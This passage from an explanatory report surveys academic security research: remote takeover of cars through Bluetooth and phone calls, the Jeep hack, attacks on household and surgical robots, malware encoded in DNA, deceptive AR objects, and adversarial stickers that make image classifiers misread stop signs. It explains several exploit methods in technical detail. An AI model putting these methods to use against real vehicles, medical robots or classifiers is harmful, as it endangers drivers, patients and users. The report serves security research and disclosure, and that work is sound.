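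The easier way was to use the driver's phone. The team wrote an Android app that looked harmless, waited for the phone to connect to a car of the right make and then sent the attack. The team did not upload the app to the public store, so the claim that drivers would install such an app is based on other malicious apps that had appeared there.

An attacker could instead pair their own device with the car by guessing the PIN. Normally the driver starts the pairing and reads the PIN from the dashboard, but the car also responded to pairing requests the driver had not started. A laptop could try eight or nine PINs a minute, and the team calculated that guessing the right one would take about ten hours per car on average. Three trials took 13.5 hours, 12.5 hours, and 15 minutes. The car has to be running the whole time, so this is a poor way to target a particular driver. It works better for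 an attacker who does not care which car they get into. If a thousand cars left a parking garage, the attacker could test PINs on all of them in parallel and expect to get into at least one within a minute.

### Through a phone call

The longest-range attack began with a call to the car. The telematics unit exchanged important data with the manufacturer's call center over the voice network, because voice coverage reached more places than mobile data. Software from the supplier Airbiquity turned the data into sound and back, like an old modem. The researchers worked out the audio protocol and found that Airbiquity's software could handle packets of up to 1,024 bytes. The program that received the packets expected no more than about 100 bytes, so a longer packet overflowed its buffer.

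The attack needed more than 300 bytes, which took at least 14 seconds to send at about 21 bytes a second, but the unit hung up on any caller that did not prove its identity within 12 seconds. To prove its identity, the caller had to answer a random challenge using a secret key, much as in the scheme the defibrillator team had proposed for implants.

The researchers tried several times to work out the key and failed, but the code around it was easier to defeat. When the car was off, each call restarted the random number generator from the same value, so an eavesdropper who recorded one correct answer could replay it. A worse mistake made the unit accept a certain kind of wrong answer for about one challenge in 256, so an attacker didn't even need a recording.

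The team therefore programmed a laptop to keep phoning the car until it received one of those challenges, which they estimated took about 128 calls on average. The laptop then changed the time limit to 60 seconds, phoned again and sent the attack. The telematics unit downloaded the rest of the malicious code over its own internet connection, and the driver got no indication that a call was in progress. The researchers also saved the attack as a sound file on an iPod, dialed the car from an office phone and took control by playing the file into the mouthpiece.

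An attacker who has broken into a car may want to send it commands later. The team tried several ways to do this, including false tire-pressure signals and the text that FM stations send along with their music. The most flexible was an internet chat channel that the telematics unit joined after the attack. The researchers connected two cars that were more than 1,000 miles apart to the channel and made both chime with a single command.

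### Who would want to do this?

Checkoway and colleagues knew of no real attacks, and they wrote that a threat requires a motive as well as the ability to attack. They called scenarios such as infecting many cars and disabling all their brakes at once "highly speculative", and instead examined two crimes with more familiar motives.

In the theft scenario, a thief phones many cars and compromises the vulnerable ones. Each compromised car sends its location and its vehicle identification number, which reveals its make, model and year. The thief picks out the expensive ones, or sells the service to other thieves who want a certain model in a certain neighborhood. The team carried out the last stage on its own car. Its code unlocked the doors, started the engine, released the gear lever and bypassed the anti-theft system, and an accomplice with no technical skill drove the car forward and backward.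 The accomplice went no farther because the researchers did not want to break the steering lock, which thieves can do with a screwdriver.

For surveillance, the team recorded conversations through the car's hands-free microphone, sent them over the internet, and had the car post its location on Twitter. An eavesdropper who did not know which car to target could search a large set of compromised ones. Checkoway and colleagues gave the example of someone who looks for expensive cars parked at Google at ten in the morning and then checks where they are at seven in the evening, probably at the drivers' homes.

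These scenarios answer the brake-line objection better than wireless access alone does. An attacker could cut a brake line instead of remotely attacking one driver's brakes, but that would not help a thief sort through thousands of parked cars by price. The mass theft remained hypothetical, however. The team had compromised two equivalent cars and did not test whether its attacks would work on the manufacturer's other models.

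### Why the flaws were there

The flaws and their remedies were mostly ordinary ones that computer companies had learned about years before. Checkoway and colleagues advised car makers to check the length of incoming data and to refuse Bluetooth pairing unless the driver had started it. An incoming call should only wake the car, which would then dial the call center itself. Car makers should also remove general-purpose programs that an ECU does not need, because the team had used such programs in its attacks. The researchers offered these measures as stopgaps until the industry could redesign the underlying architecture.

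They gave two reasons why car makers had not learned them too. One was that nobody had been attacking cars. Until cars had network connections, anyone close enough to tamper with the software could also damage the car by hand. This objection to the 2010 study had once been a sound basis for design, but manufacturers kept relying on it after adding Bluetooth and cellular links.

The other reason was how the industry buys its parts. Nearly all the flaws occurred where code from different organizations met. In the phone attack, the mistake was in the code that connected Airbiquity's modem software to the rest of the telematics unit, not in the modem software itself. The unit's programmers had not allowed for packets as large as the modem could deliver. The Bluetooth flaw arose in the same way, and the forgotten update feature in the CD player was another case of a manufacturer not knowing what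 a supplier had built.

A car maker gives a supplier a specification and receives a finished component, which works well for mechanical parts. With software, the maker often never sees the source code, because suppliers treat it as a trade secret. Each supplier tests its own part against the specification, and nobody is well placed to test the assumptions built into one part about another. Checkoway and colleagues based this account on one model, the Impala, and on conversations with people in the industry, so it is better supported for that model than for cars in general.

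### Five years to a fix

In the spring of 2010, the team privately told General Motors (GM) and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, about the remote attack. It gave the attack code only to GM. Because the papers did not identify the car, two other car-hacking specialists still believed five years later that it was a Chevrolet Malibu.

Koscher told the lab that shortly after the disclosure, GM appointed a vice president of product security to lead a new division of more than 100 people. In 2012, the military research agency DARPA announced High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a program with over $60 million for building software that engineers can prove free of certain flaws. Koscher describes HACMS as "partially inspired by our work". Both accounts come from a member of the team, but he also told the lab that the makers of pacemakers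 and voting machines had been slow to act on Kohno's earlier research.

Repairing the cars already on the road took much longer, as WIRED reported in September 2015. GM fixed the flaws in later versions of OnStar. For the older units, it had the phone company Verizon block connections to any server that did not belong to GM. The researchers soon found that about once in every 10 or 12 restarts, their Impala joined the network in a way that avoided the block. GM adjusted the block, but the team still demonstrated the attack for a PBS documentary in 2012 and for the CBS program *60 Minutes* in late 2014. GM sent new software to the cars over the cellular network between November 2014 and early 2015. Checkoway estimated that several million vulnerable vehicles had still been on the road.

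GM's head of product cybersecurity, Jeff Massimilla, admitted to WIRED that the company had not been organized to deal with the problem in 2010. The researchers were forgiving, and Savage said that the whole industry lacked the software update capabilities that computer companies took for granted. He had seen no sign that criminals had found the flaw during those years, though he acknowledged that a government's hackers could have used it unnoticed.

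### The Jeep

With a grant from DARPA, Charlie Miller, then a security engineer at Twitter, and Chris Valasek of the security company IOActive took control of a Ford Escape and a Toyota Prius through a physical connection. Unlike the academic team, they published the exact messages they used. The industry responded as it had to Koscher's team. Toyota said that it aimed to prevent hacking by a wireless device outside the vehicle, and that its systems were "robust and secure".

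So the pair looked for a car they could attack from a distance, and chose a 2014 Jeep Cherokee. *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (Valasek and Miller, 2015) describes a simpler way in than the phone call to the Impala. The Jeep's radio ran a service that its internal programs used to communicate. The service was open to outsiders, required no password and included a function that would run any command it received. At first the pair reached it over the car's Wi-Fi, which has a range of about 32 meters. They then found it was also open on Sprint's cellular network, where any Sprint device in the country could connect to any other. The radio's main processor could not send CAN frames freely, so they replaced the software on a second chip that could.

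In a demonstration, the researchers took control of a Jeep while a WIRED reporter was driving it on a highway near St. Louis (Hackett, 2015, *Wired Jeep hack*). They cut the transmission and later disabled the brakes, and the car ended up in a ditch, according to Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat*.

Headlines often left out the limits of their control. The pair's published methods for disabling the Jeep's brakes and turning its wheel worked only at low speed, because most of its ECUs ignored diagnostic commands above about 5 to 10 mph. The Jeep also handled contradictory messages better than the Prius. The Prius braked when the pair flooded it with false orders to brake, whereas the Jeep's brake unit turned off automatic collision braking when it received false orders that conflicted with the genuine ones. The pair also had to silence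 the Jeep's real parking-assist unit before they could steer the car.

To estimate how many vehicles were vulnerable, Valasek and Miller scanned Sprint's network without breaking into anything. They found 2,695 vehicles, with only 21 duplicates. They then applied a method biologists use to estimate animal populations, in which few repeat sightings imply a large population. This gave an estimate of 292,000 to 471,000 vehicles, far below the true number.

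The pair had first told the manufacturer, Fiat Chrysler, about the open service in October 2014, and in May 2015 they told the company that it could be reached over the cellular network. Fiat Chrysler released a patch on July 16, and WIRED published its story on July 21. Three days later, Sprint blocked the traffic that the attack depended on and Fiat Chrysler announced a recall of 1.4 million vehicles. CERT/CC, a US center that coordinates reports of software vulnerabilities, cited the 2011 paper as similar research in its public notice about the flaw.

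### Did secrecy slow the repair?

Miller told WIRED that he and Valasek had chosen a public spectacle because the academics' work "didn't have the impact we wanted to have". GM took nearly five years to fix the problem and Fiat Chrysler took nine months, which seems to support him, although by 2015 the industry had had years to think about such attacks, and Fiat Chrysler had known since March that the pair would present their findings in August. Savage argued that publicity in 2010 could have helped criminals rebuild the attack while GM had no way to protect its customers. That is plausible, because GM evidently needed years to find a way to update the old units remotely, though more pressure might have made it start looking sooner.

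Savage had nevertheless changed his practice by 2015. That August, he, Koscher and others showed they could hijack cars through a small device that drivers plug into the OBD-II port for insurance, and this time they named every company whose flaws they had used. He told WIRED that car makers could no longer use ignorance as an excuse and that the problem was now one of resources and will. Miller and Valasek listed General Motors as their affiliation in *Ten Years After the Jeep Hack* (2025).

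### From research to regulation

The academic team won an IEEE Test of Time Award in 2020 for the 2010 paper and a USENIX Test of Time Award in 2025 for the 2011 paper. It also received the Golden Goose Award, which Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director Awarded Test of Time Honor for Auto Security Research* mentions. The UW Security and Privacy Research Lab says that new standards for car security and a research division at NHTSA can be "directly traced" to the collaboration. But the lab is describing its own work, and other attacks, especially the one on the Jeep, came after the papers and before the standards.

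The main technical standard is ISO/SAE 21434, which two standards organizations published in 2021. It requires a car maker to analyze threats and assess risks from a vehicle's design to its disposal. It also requires the maker and its suppliers to agree on who is responsible for which security tasks. This addresses the kind of gap between companies where Checkoway and colleagues had found most of the flaws. The standard is voluntary, but makers use it to show that they comply with regulations.

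UN Regulation 155 is legally binding in the countries that apply it. It requires a manufacturer to have an approved system for managing cybersecurity, including risks from suppliers, before it can get approval for a type of vehicle. An annex lists threats that include false messages on the CAN bus, infected media and devices plugged into the diagnostic port, all of which the Washington and San Diego researchers had demonstrated or exploited. The European Union applied the regulation to new types of vehicle in July 2022 and to new vehicles of existing types in July 2024. The United States does not take part in the UN agreement behind the regulation, and NHTSA has relied on voluntary guidance for car makers.

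An analysis of threats can still start from a mistaken assumption. In December 2024, researchers working with Hyundai reported new ways to reach the internal networks of cars, aircraft and factories wirelessly. According to Georgia Tech's *Scientists Find Vehicles Susceptible to Remote Cyberattacks in Award-Winning Paper*, people had traditionally assumed that attackers needed physical access to influence those networks.

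## How does the lab test technologies that few people use yet?

Lab members test new, rare or experimental technologies by attacking the closest thing they can obtain and drawing lessons for later versions. Between 2009 and 2024, they did this with household robots, a surgical robot, DNA sequencing software and augmented reality. The lab and its partners also attacked cars and heart implants, but millions of people already had those. With the less common technologies, which had no known attackers, the researchers had to guess what the finished products would look like and who would want to attack them.

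### Robots in the home

In *A Spotlight on Security and Privacy Risks with Future Household Robots* (2009), Denning, Matuszek and colleagues tested three robots that cost about $250 to $350. The Rovio, a camera on wheels for watching over a home, and the Spykee, a "spy" toy for children, had gone on sale in late 2008. The RoboSapien V2, a walking toy with hands, dated from 2005. The team considered attacks by a stranger driving past, a neighbor with plenty of time to break into the home's wireless network, and someone elsewhere on the internet.

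The Rovio had no password by default. If the owner set one, the login page sent it without encryption. Even with a password set, anyone who could reach the robot over the network could watch its video without logging in. The Spykee encrypted its connection to a distant user, but neither end checked the other's identity. The team used a computer between the two ends to impersonate each to the other, and captured the login details and the video. The Spykee chimed when someone logged in, but an attacker could immediately turn down its volume.

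The RoboSapien seemed harmless by comparison. It was operated by an infrared remote control and sent no video. It could lift 250 grams, but it could not open a door or light a match. The researchers then made the RoboSapien pick up a set of keys and hold them in front of the Rovio's camera. Other researchers had already shown how to copy a key from a photograph, though Denning's team did not make a copy. The scenario was contrived, since someone would first have had to place an infrared repeater in the house. But it revealed a risk that neither robot posed alone, and that a manufacturer testing only its own product would miss.

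Denning and colleagues expected much more capable robots within five to ten years, so they ended with questions for designers, such as who else will be in the room and what the robot could do when combined with other devices. Their evidence about those future robots was indirect, and the flaws they found in the toys were ordinary ones that existing security practices could have prevented. In a later lecture, *Some example UW security lab projects, related to emerging technologies*, Kohno drew a more modest lesson from the toys, that security was not a priority for consumers or developers.

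### A surgical robot on a public network

The Raven II is a two-armed robot for research on remote surgery. Bonaci, Herron and colleagues attacked one in *To Make a Robot Secure* (2015), when 12 universities were using the robot. Engineers hoped surgeons would eventually operate from far away on patients in war zones, disaster areas and poor rural regions. They had already tested a Raven in the Mojave Desert, with a drone relaying the last part of the internet connection.

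The threat model concentrated on the network between the surgeon's console and the robot, especially the wireless link near the robot. One kind of attacker intercepts messages and changes or delays them. Another only listens at first, then adds false messages. The model left out attackers who tamper with the robot or the console, because staff would probably guard both.

Twenty students used the robot to move three rubber blocks between pegs, a simplified version of a standard exercise for surgeons. Without interference, the three participants whose times the paper lists needed 33 to 65 seconds. When the team added random delays of up to 0.7 seconds, they took 72 to 745 seconds. The team also altered participants' commands. Even when the attack swapped the robot's left and right arms, participants adjusted within about 1.5 seconds, and all five who rated these attacks finished the task.

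Taking full control of the robot was easy. The surgeon's console sent about 1,000 numbered messages a second, and the robot ignored any message with a lower number than the last one it had accepted. It also accepted messages from any sender. The researchers read one genuine message and sent their own with a slightly higher number. The robot treated the gap in the numbers as lost data, followed the false message, and then ignored the surgeon's messages as out of date.

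An attacker could also stop the operation with a single message. The Raven has an emergency stop that protects patients from accidents by halting the robot if a command would move an arm too fast or into a forbidden area. The team sent such commands repeatedly, which kept anyone from restarting the robot.

Encryption and authentication would block many of these attacks. In a test on a separate computer, encryption used about 3 megabytes of extra memory and did not noticeably increase processor use. However, Bonaci and colleagues doubted that encryption would be fast enough for the robot's video, and it cannot stop an attacker from flooding the network. The Raven accepted commands from any sender, which was almost certainly an oversight, so other surgical robots may not be as easy to take over. The problem with the emergency stop is likely to affect other robots too.

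Remote surgery developed slowly enough for security researchers to stay involved. Kohno's publication list, *Scientific / Technical Articles, Papers, and Reports*, includes a 2021 workshop report on the barriers to remote surgery in rural areas. In 2022 he also co-authored a simulation study and a pilot study of a remote heart procedure at a rural hospital.

### A program written in DNA

In *Computer Security, Privacy, and DNA Sequencing*, Ney, Koscher and colleagues (2017) asked whether an attacker could use a strand of DNA to take over the computer that analyzes it. The cost of sequencing, or reading, a human genome on machines made by Illumina, the dominant manufacturer, had fallen from around $100,000 in 2009 to $1,000 in 2014. Many laboratories sent their samples to outside facilities. The team knew of no attack on the software that processed the results.

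An attacker might send malicious DNA to such a facility, or contaminate a blood or saliva sample that someone else is submitting for sequencing. An attacker could also upload a malicious data file to a public archive, which requires no physical sample.

DNA is a chain of four chemical units, known by the letters A, C, G and T. A sequencing machine reads many short stretches of it, called reads, and writes them to a file as lines of letters. Other programs then clean up, compress and analyze the data. The team chose a compression program called fqzcomp and made its own version, which stored each letter as two bits:

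- A = 00
- C = 01
- G = 10
- T = 11

Four letters of DNA therefore make one byte, enough for one character of text. The letter "s", for example, is 01110011 in the standard computer code, which becomes CTAT in DNA. An attacker can translate a whole command this way and order the matching strand. When the program compresses the read, it turns the DNA back into the original bytes. The read is too long for the memory set aside for it and causes a buffer overflow, as the altered song did in the car's CD player.

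The first design was 94 bytes long, or 376 letters of DNA, and the company that was supposed to make the strand could not produce it. Parts of it were too repetitive, which can make a strand fold back on itself. It had 13 Ts in a row, but the company allowed at most nine. In places it had too few Cs and Gs, which bind the two halves of the DNA together more strongly than As and Ts. The design was also too long for the team's sequencing machine, which could read no more than 300 letters at a time.

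The researchers shortened the attack to 43 bytes by relying on software already present on the target computer. The new command made that computer connect to the team's server and accept instructions from it. Most of the command's characters were lowercase letters, which supplied plenty of Cs because their codes begin with 01, the bits that represent C. One stretch still had too few Cs and Gs, so the team changed a number in the command from 3, which is encoded as ATAT, to 9, which is encoded as ATGC. The company accepted the order, which had a retail price of $89.

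The final strand had 176 letters, including four that a programming mistake had added. Sequencing produced 811,118 reads, divided among four files. The team ran its altered program on the first file, and the program immediately contacted the server and gave the researchers control of the computer.

The attack would not work every time, because a single misread letter would ruin it, and 76.2% of the reads had no errors. The machine also reads strands in either direction at random, and the command makes sense in only one of them. Of the error-free reads, 49.1% ran the right way, so 37.4% of all reads contained a working copy. The altered program overflowed on the first read in a file, so that read had to be a working copy. Ney and colleagues therefore calculated a 37.4% chance of success with one file and an 84.5% chance of at least one success with four. In their experiment, only the first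 of the four files worked. The percentages are estimates from one sequencing run, since the team did not repeat the whole attack many times.

### Did the planted flaw spoil the experiment?

The researchers had put the flaw into fqzcomp themselves and had switched off three common protections against buffer overflows. Nextgov, in *These Scientists Took Over a Computer by Encoding Malware in DNA* (2017), called the planted flaw "a bit of a cheat". Yaniv Erlich, a geneticist at Columbia University, told Nextgov that he liked the creativity but found the attack unrealistic. Most sequencing centers would notice the malfunction and fix it, so an attacker would have to act at exactly the right moment.

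The team replied in part that it wanted to learn about the obstacles specific to DNA. Kohno told Inside Precision Medicine, in *DNA as Malware*, that the attack would have been easy if the team had needed to write it only in 1s and 0s. A planted flaw was reasonable for studying those obstacles because it let the researchers concentrate on making and reading the strand, but it could not show that a real laboratory was vulnerable.

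The team examined 13 open-source programs for processing DNA data, nearly all of which biologists were using. It compared them with 10 programs, such as web servers, that attackers had probably been targeting for years.

| Measure, per 1,000 lines of code | DNA programs | Comparison programs |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to functions known to be unsafe | 2.005 | 0.185 |
| Fixed-size buffers | 6.729 | 7.312 |

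The DNA programs called unsafe functions about 11 times as often, a statistically significant difference, but did not have more fixed-size buffers. Neither count proves that a program has an exploitable flaw, so the researchers looked further and found buffer overflows in three of the 13 programs. One, fastx-toolkit, set aside space for 2,000 letters but mistakenly accepted reads of up to 25,000. Its programmer had left a comment beside the limit: "that's pretty arbitrary... should be enough for now". The team made all three programs crash but did not develop the crashes into working attacks.

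The three flaws support a warning about malicious files better than one about malicious DNA, though Techdirt, in *The Ultimate Virus*, took them as a sign that the DNA approach was not completely unrealistic. Two of the programs overflowed only on reads longer than 2,000 or 5,000 letters, far more than the team's sequencing machine could produce. Some newer machines could produce reads of more than 60,000 letters, but few laboratories used them. The third flaw, in a program called samtools, required a malformed file header, which an attacker could write on a computer without any DNA. The researchers seem to have ranked the two threats the same way, since R&D World reported their view that malicious DNA was arguably not the first thing an attacker would try.

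The experiment also revealed a leak between samples that did not depend on the planted flaw. Sequencing facilities often label several customers' samples, run them together and sort the reads afterward. Biologists already knew that imperfect sorting caused errors, but Ney and colleagues considered how an attacker could use it. Their own results included 112 reads from another research group's sample, and 37 copies of their malicious sequence had ended up in the other group's file. The leak exposed only 0.007% of the other group's data, but a few reads can reveal which species a company is studying.

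The team told the programs' maintainers about its findings, and many said they had not considered security. In 2020, as Tech Policy Lab reports, the researchers found that an attacker could extract a large share of other users' genetic markers from GEDmatch, the largest third-party genealogy service. An attacker could also upload false data that made a stranger look like a relative. The attack used data files, which the 2017 survey had suggested were the more practical route.

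### Virtual objects that deceive

Augmented reality (AR) adds computer-generated images or sounds to a person's view of the real world, through a phone or a headset. Roesner (2017) writes in *Who Is Thinking About Security and Privacy for Augmented Reality*, an MIT Technology Review article, that her group began this work in 2011, before Google announced its Glass headset. There were few devices to attack, so the group began by listing threats. *Security and Privacy for Augmented Reality Systems* (Roesner, Kohno and Molnar, 2014), which Molnar worked on from Microsoft Research, describes these concerns. For example, an AR device's camera could expose private information, and its display could mislead the wearer.

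In *How to Safely Augment Reality* (2016), Lebeck, Kohno and Roesner asked how an operating system should control what several apps display at once. The abstract of a related research grant, reproduced on Grantome, gives the example of a windshield app whose advertisements hide pedestrians or road signs. When Microsoft's HoloLens headset became available, the group could study people's reactions. Some participants interviewed for *Towards Security and Privacy for Multi-User Augmented Reality* (Lebeck, Ruth and colleagues, 2018) stepped around virtual objects because they were afraid of tripping over them. Their behavior made it more plausible that a false image could cause physical harm.

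By 2024 the researchers could attack commercial systems. In *When the User Is Inside the User Interface*, Cheng, Bhattacharya and colleagues studied conflicts between two pieces of code in the same app, such as a shopping app and the advertising software inside it. They built one attack on each of five platforms.

| Platform | Effect of the attack | Method |
|---|---|---|
| ARKit (Apple) | A tap on a "free cookie" offer counts as a tap on an advertisement | Place two objects in the same spot |
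| HoloLens (Microsoft) | The user cannot select anything | Surround the user with an invisible box |
| ARCore (Google) | An advertisement outside the user's view receives false clicks | Generate input from a program |
| Oculus (Meta) | The attacker learns a PIN, and the login still works | Cover the keypad with invisible objects and pass on each press |
| WebXR (web browsers) | A competitor's advertisement disappears | Put a transparent object in front of it |

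The team then tested how all five platforms handled overlapping objects, invisible objects and artificial input, repeating each test five times. Every platform allowed at least three of the attacks. None let an app distinguish a real user's input from input generated by a program. Banning these features would be impractical because legitimate apps use them too. Pokémon Go, for instance, uses invisible objects as placeholders for characters still in development.

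Cheng and colleagues reported their findings to the companies. Roesner's group had been in contact with the main ones for years, according to Roesner's project summary, *CAREER Towards Secure Augmented Reality Platforms*. Yet more than a decade after the group began its work, the platforms still lacked a way to check where input came from, although engineers had already developed one for flat screens. In 2016 the group was also planning for several apps to share a user's view, but in 2024 it still described that as a future development.

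### Is it right to publish an attack before anyone has tried it?

Changing a design costs less than repairing products already in use, so Roesner wanted AR companies to act before their designs were "set in stone". The University of Washington's *Computer Security and Privacy in DNA Sequencing*, a page of questions and answers about the 2017 study, makes a similar argument in answer to "Are you helping the bad guys?" It cites the car and medical implant industries as ones that improved their security after researchers exposed the risks. These are weak examples of early intervention, because both products were already on the market and General Motors took almost five years to repair its older cars.

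Acting early can also do harm if the predicted attacks never happen. Denning wrote that attacks on implants had "yet to manifest", while badly designed security would take up patients' and medical staff's time and effort and limit their access to the device. A designer who overestimates the threat may add protections that lock out an emergency doctor.

How much a publication helps attackers depends on what it contains. Ney and colleagues printed their entire DNA sequence, but it worked only against a program to which they had added a flaw. This made the experiment less realistic but safer to publish. Denning and colleagues printed the form of the web address that opened a Rovio's video without a password, when the robot had been on sale for about a year, although parents and other buyers needed to know only about the flaw.

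Telling the public about a security flaw can cause harm even if no attacker exploits it. Kohno, Acar and Loh (2023) discuss such conflicts through invented dilemmas in *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems*. Acar works on computer security at Paderborn and George Washington universities, and Loh is an ethicist at the University of Tübingen. George Washington University's *Furthering the Discussion Around Ethics in Computer Security Through Philosophy* summarizes one dilemma, in which researchers find a flaw in a medical device. They are certain that nobody will ever exploit it, but they know that news of the flaw could harm patients.

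A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, has a strong reason to keep the flaw secret. A deontologist, who judges actions by duties and rights, may answer that patients have a right to be informed. Kohno and colleagues do not say which choice is correct, because they wanted to improve how security researchers discuss such questions. Their example leaves out the main difficulty in the lab's own work, which is that nobody can be certain about future attackers. Before publishing, researchers have to estimate how likely an attack is and how much their paper would increase that likelihood. If nobody is known to have attacked a technology, they have no past cases to base either estimate on.

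## How do stickers make a classifier misread a stop sign?

In 2017, researchers stuck a few black and white rectangles on a real stop sign and photographed it from 15 positions. A classifier labeled it a 45 mph speed limit sign in all 15 photographs, although the word STOP was still legible. The researchers had placed the haphazard-looking rectangles where a program found that a change would affect the classifier most. They called their method Robust Physical Perturbations, or RP2.

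Ivan Evtimov, Earlence Fernandes and Kohno worked on the sticker attack at the University of Washington, with Kevin Eykholt and Atul Prakash at the University of Michigan, Bo Li and Dawn Song at the University of California, Berkeley, and Amir Rahmati at Stony Brook University and Samsung. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method and tested it on road signs. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) was the final version, presented at a leading computer vision conference. By then Chaowei Xiao had joined the team, which had added tests on household objects.

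### What the attacker can do

In RP2's threat model, the attacker can change only objects in view of the car's camera, and cannot alter data inside the car or the examples used to train the classifier. An attacker who could feed false images directly into the car's computer would not need stickers. Because people will also see the changes, they should look like something people already ignore, such as graffiti.

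Evtimov and colleagues assumed that the attacker has white-box access to the classifier. They defended this assumption with Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if its opponents know how it works. They also argued that a black-box attacker can usually build a similar model by probing the real one. Other researchers had done this with digital images, but the team did not try it with stickers and called it an open question.

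Attacking a physical sign is harder than attacking a digital image. In a digital attack, the attacker chooses the exact pixel values the classifier receives, and can change the sky and trees behind the sign as well as the sign itself. On the road, the attacker can't control the background, which shifts as the car moves. Printers reproduce colors imperfectly, and a camera may miss faint changes. The sign also changes size and shape in the image as the car approaches, and software then resizes the image to fit the classifier's input.

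### Printed pictures and printed glasses

Other researchers had already shown that adversarial examples could still fool a classifier after being photographed. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, printed altered pictures on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone, and gave the cropped photographs to Inception v3, a widely used classifier of everyday objects. Their simplest method checks whether raising or lowering each pixel value makes the correct label less likely, then moves every value by the same small amount in that direction. With a shift of 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, the classifier correctly labeled 36.4% of the photographs of altered pictures, compared with 79.8% of the photographs of unaltered ones.

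A more refined method cut the classifier's accuracy to 1.0% on the altered files, but accuracy recovered to 60.0% on photographs of the printed versions. The subtle changes apparently depended on exact pixel values that printing and photographing did not preserve. Kurakin and colleagues had not accounted for the camera when they designed the changes, and they expected attacks that did so to work better.

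Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues made such an allowance the same year in *Accessorize to a Crime*. They printed patterned eyeglass frames that caused face-recognition software to misidentify the wearer. Their program searched for one pattern that would work across a set of photographs. It could change only the frames, which covered about 6.5% of the image, and it avoided colors the printer could not reproduce. When one of the researchers, a 41-year-old man, wore a pair, the software identified him as the actress Milla Jovovich in 87.87% of photographs. Another tried to pass as the actor Clive Owen and succeeded in only 16.13%.

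RP2 uses all of these techniques, but its original contribution is to address changing viewing conditions. Sharif and colleagues stood at a fixed distance from the camera, in a room without exterior windows, whereas a car's camera sees a sign from many distances and angles. It was unclear whether an attack could work despite that much variation. Lu and colleagues had recently tried three existing methods on printed road signs and concluded that the attacks failed when the viewing distance and angle changed.

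*Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), which describes a later attack using a dotted sticker on the camera, credits Kurakin's group with the first real-world attack. Kurakin and colleagues made their results public before Sharif's group did, but acknowledged that the other group had submitted its paper to a conference earlier.

### From one image to many

To a computer, an image is a list of numbers that give the red, green and blue brightness of each pixel. If x is the original image and δ is the attacker's change, the altered image is x + δ. The classifier, f, gives each possible label a probability, often called its confidence. The attacker wants a target label, y, to get the highest probability.

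A loss function, J, measures how far the classifier's output is from that target. A common choice, which Kurakin and colleagues used, is the negative logarithm of a label's probability. If the classifier gives "speed limit 45" a probability of 0.02, the loss for that target is about 3.9. If the probability rises to 0.64, the loss falls to about 0.45. To attack a single image, a program looks for the δ that makes this sum as small as possible:

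J(f(x + δ), y) + λ‖δ‖

Here ‖δ‖ is the overall size of the change, and λ is a number the attacker sets to decide how much that size matters. A higher λ produces a fainter change, which may also be less effective.

White-box access makes the search practical. In *Physical Attacks on Deep Learning Systems*, a lecture for a University of Washington course, Evtimov explained that the attacker can calculate how quickly the loss rises or falls as each pixel changes. The program adjusts every pixel's value slightly in the direction that reduces the sum, recalculates, and repeats. Engineers train a classifier in much the same way, but training adjusts the classifier's internal settings instead of the images.

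The perturbation this search finds fits one photograph and may fail on another. RP2 extends the formula to find one that works on a real sign.

The extended formula includes a mask, M, a grid with a 1 for every pixel the attacker may change and a 0 everywhere else. The program multiplies δ by the mask, pixel by pixel, which removes any change to the background. A mask can cover the whole sign or just the patches where stickers will go.

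The program also minimizes the average loss across many images of the sign, x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub> and so on. The team photographed signs from different distances and angles and in different light, and used 34 photographs for the version of the attack that covers the whole sign. For more variety, it cropped and distorted the photographs on a computer and changed their brightness. A pattern that works in only one image does little to lower the average, so the program favors patterns that work in most of them.

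The pattern also has to follow the sign. If the sign looks small and tilted in one photograph, a real sticker on it would look small and tilted too. An alignment function, T<sub>i</sub>, therefore makes the same adjustment to the pattern before the program adds it to image x<sub>i</sub>. With these pieces in place, RP2 looks for the δ that minimizes:

λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + the average over all images of J(f(x<sub>i</sub> + T<sub>i</sub>(M·δ)), y)

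NPS stands for the non-printability score, a penalty for colors that a printer cannot produce.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, developed the same kind of average at about the same time, in a more general form called Expectation Over Transformation. Their program needs no photographs of the object because it generates new views at each step, with random angles, lighting and camera noise, and adjusts the pattern to work across them. Because the program can simulate a solid object from any side, the team could make a 3D-printed turtle that Inception v3 labeled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs, and a 3D-printed baseball that it labeled an espresso in 59 of 100.

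Athalye and colleagues objected that RP2 requires taking and preparing many photographs of each new object, and that it does not obviously extend to three dimensions. Both criticisms are fair, but neither matters much for a flat sign that anyone can photograph. Real photographs also capture effects of light and lenses that a simulation has to approximate. Athalye and colleagues called their own simulation crude, but it was good enough for their turtle to fool a classifier.

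### Colors that a printer can produce

Without a penalty, the program might produce a pattern that depends on colors no printer can make. RP2's penalty is the non-printability score, which it takes from Sharif and colleagues. For each pixel in the pattern, the program measures the distance between the pixel's color and every color on a list of printable ones, then multiplies those distances together. The score is the sum of these products over all the pixels.

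A small invented example shows how this works. Suppose that 0 is black and 1 is white, and that a printer can produce only two shades, a dark gray of 0.1 and an off-white of 0.8. The pattern has three pixels:

| Shade wanted | Distance from 0.1 | Distance from 0.8 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.1225 |

The total score is 0.3025. The off-white pixel adds nothing because it exactly matches a printable shade, and one match makes the whole product zero. The program will lower the score by changing the pure white pixel to off-white, unless pure white misleads the classifier enough to outweigh the penalty.

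Each color has three components. Sharif and colleagues made their list of printable colors by printing a palette that covered a fifth of all possible colors and photographing it. This gave them more than 10,000 distinct colors, too many to use in every calculation, so they reduced the list to 30 representative ones.

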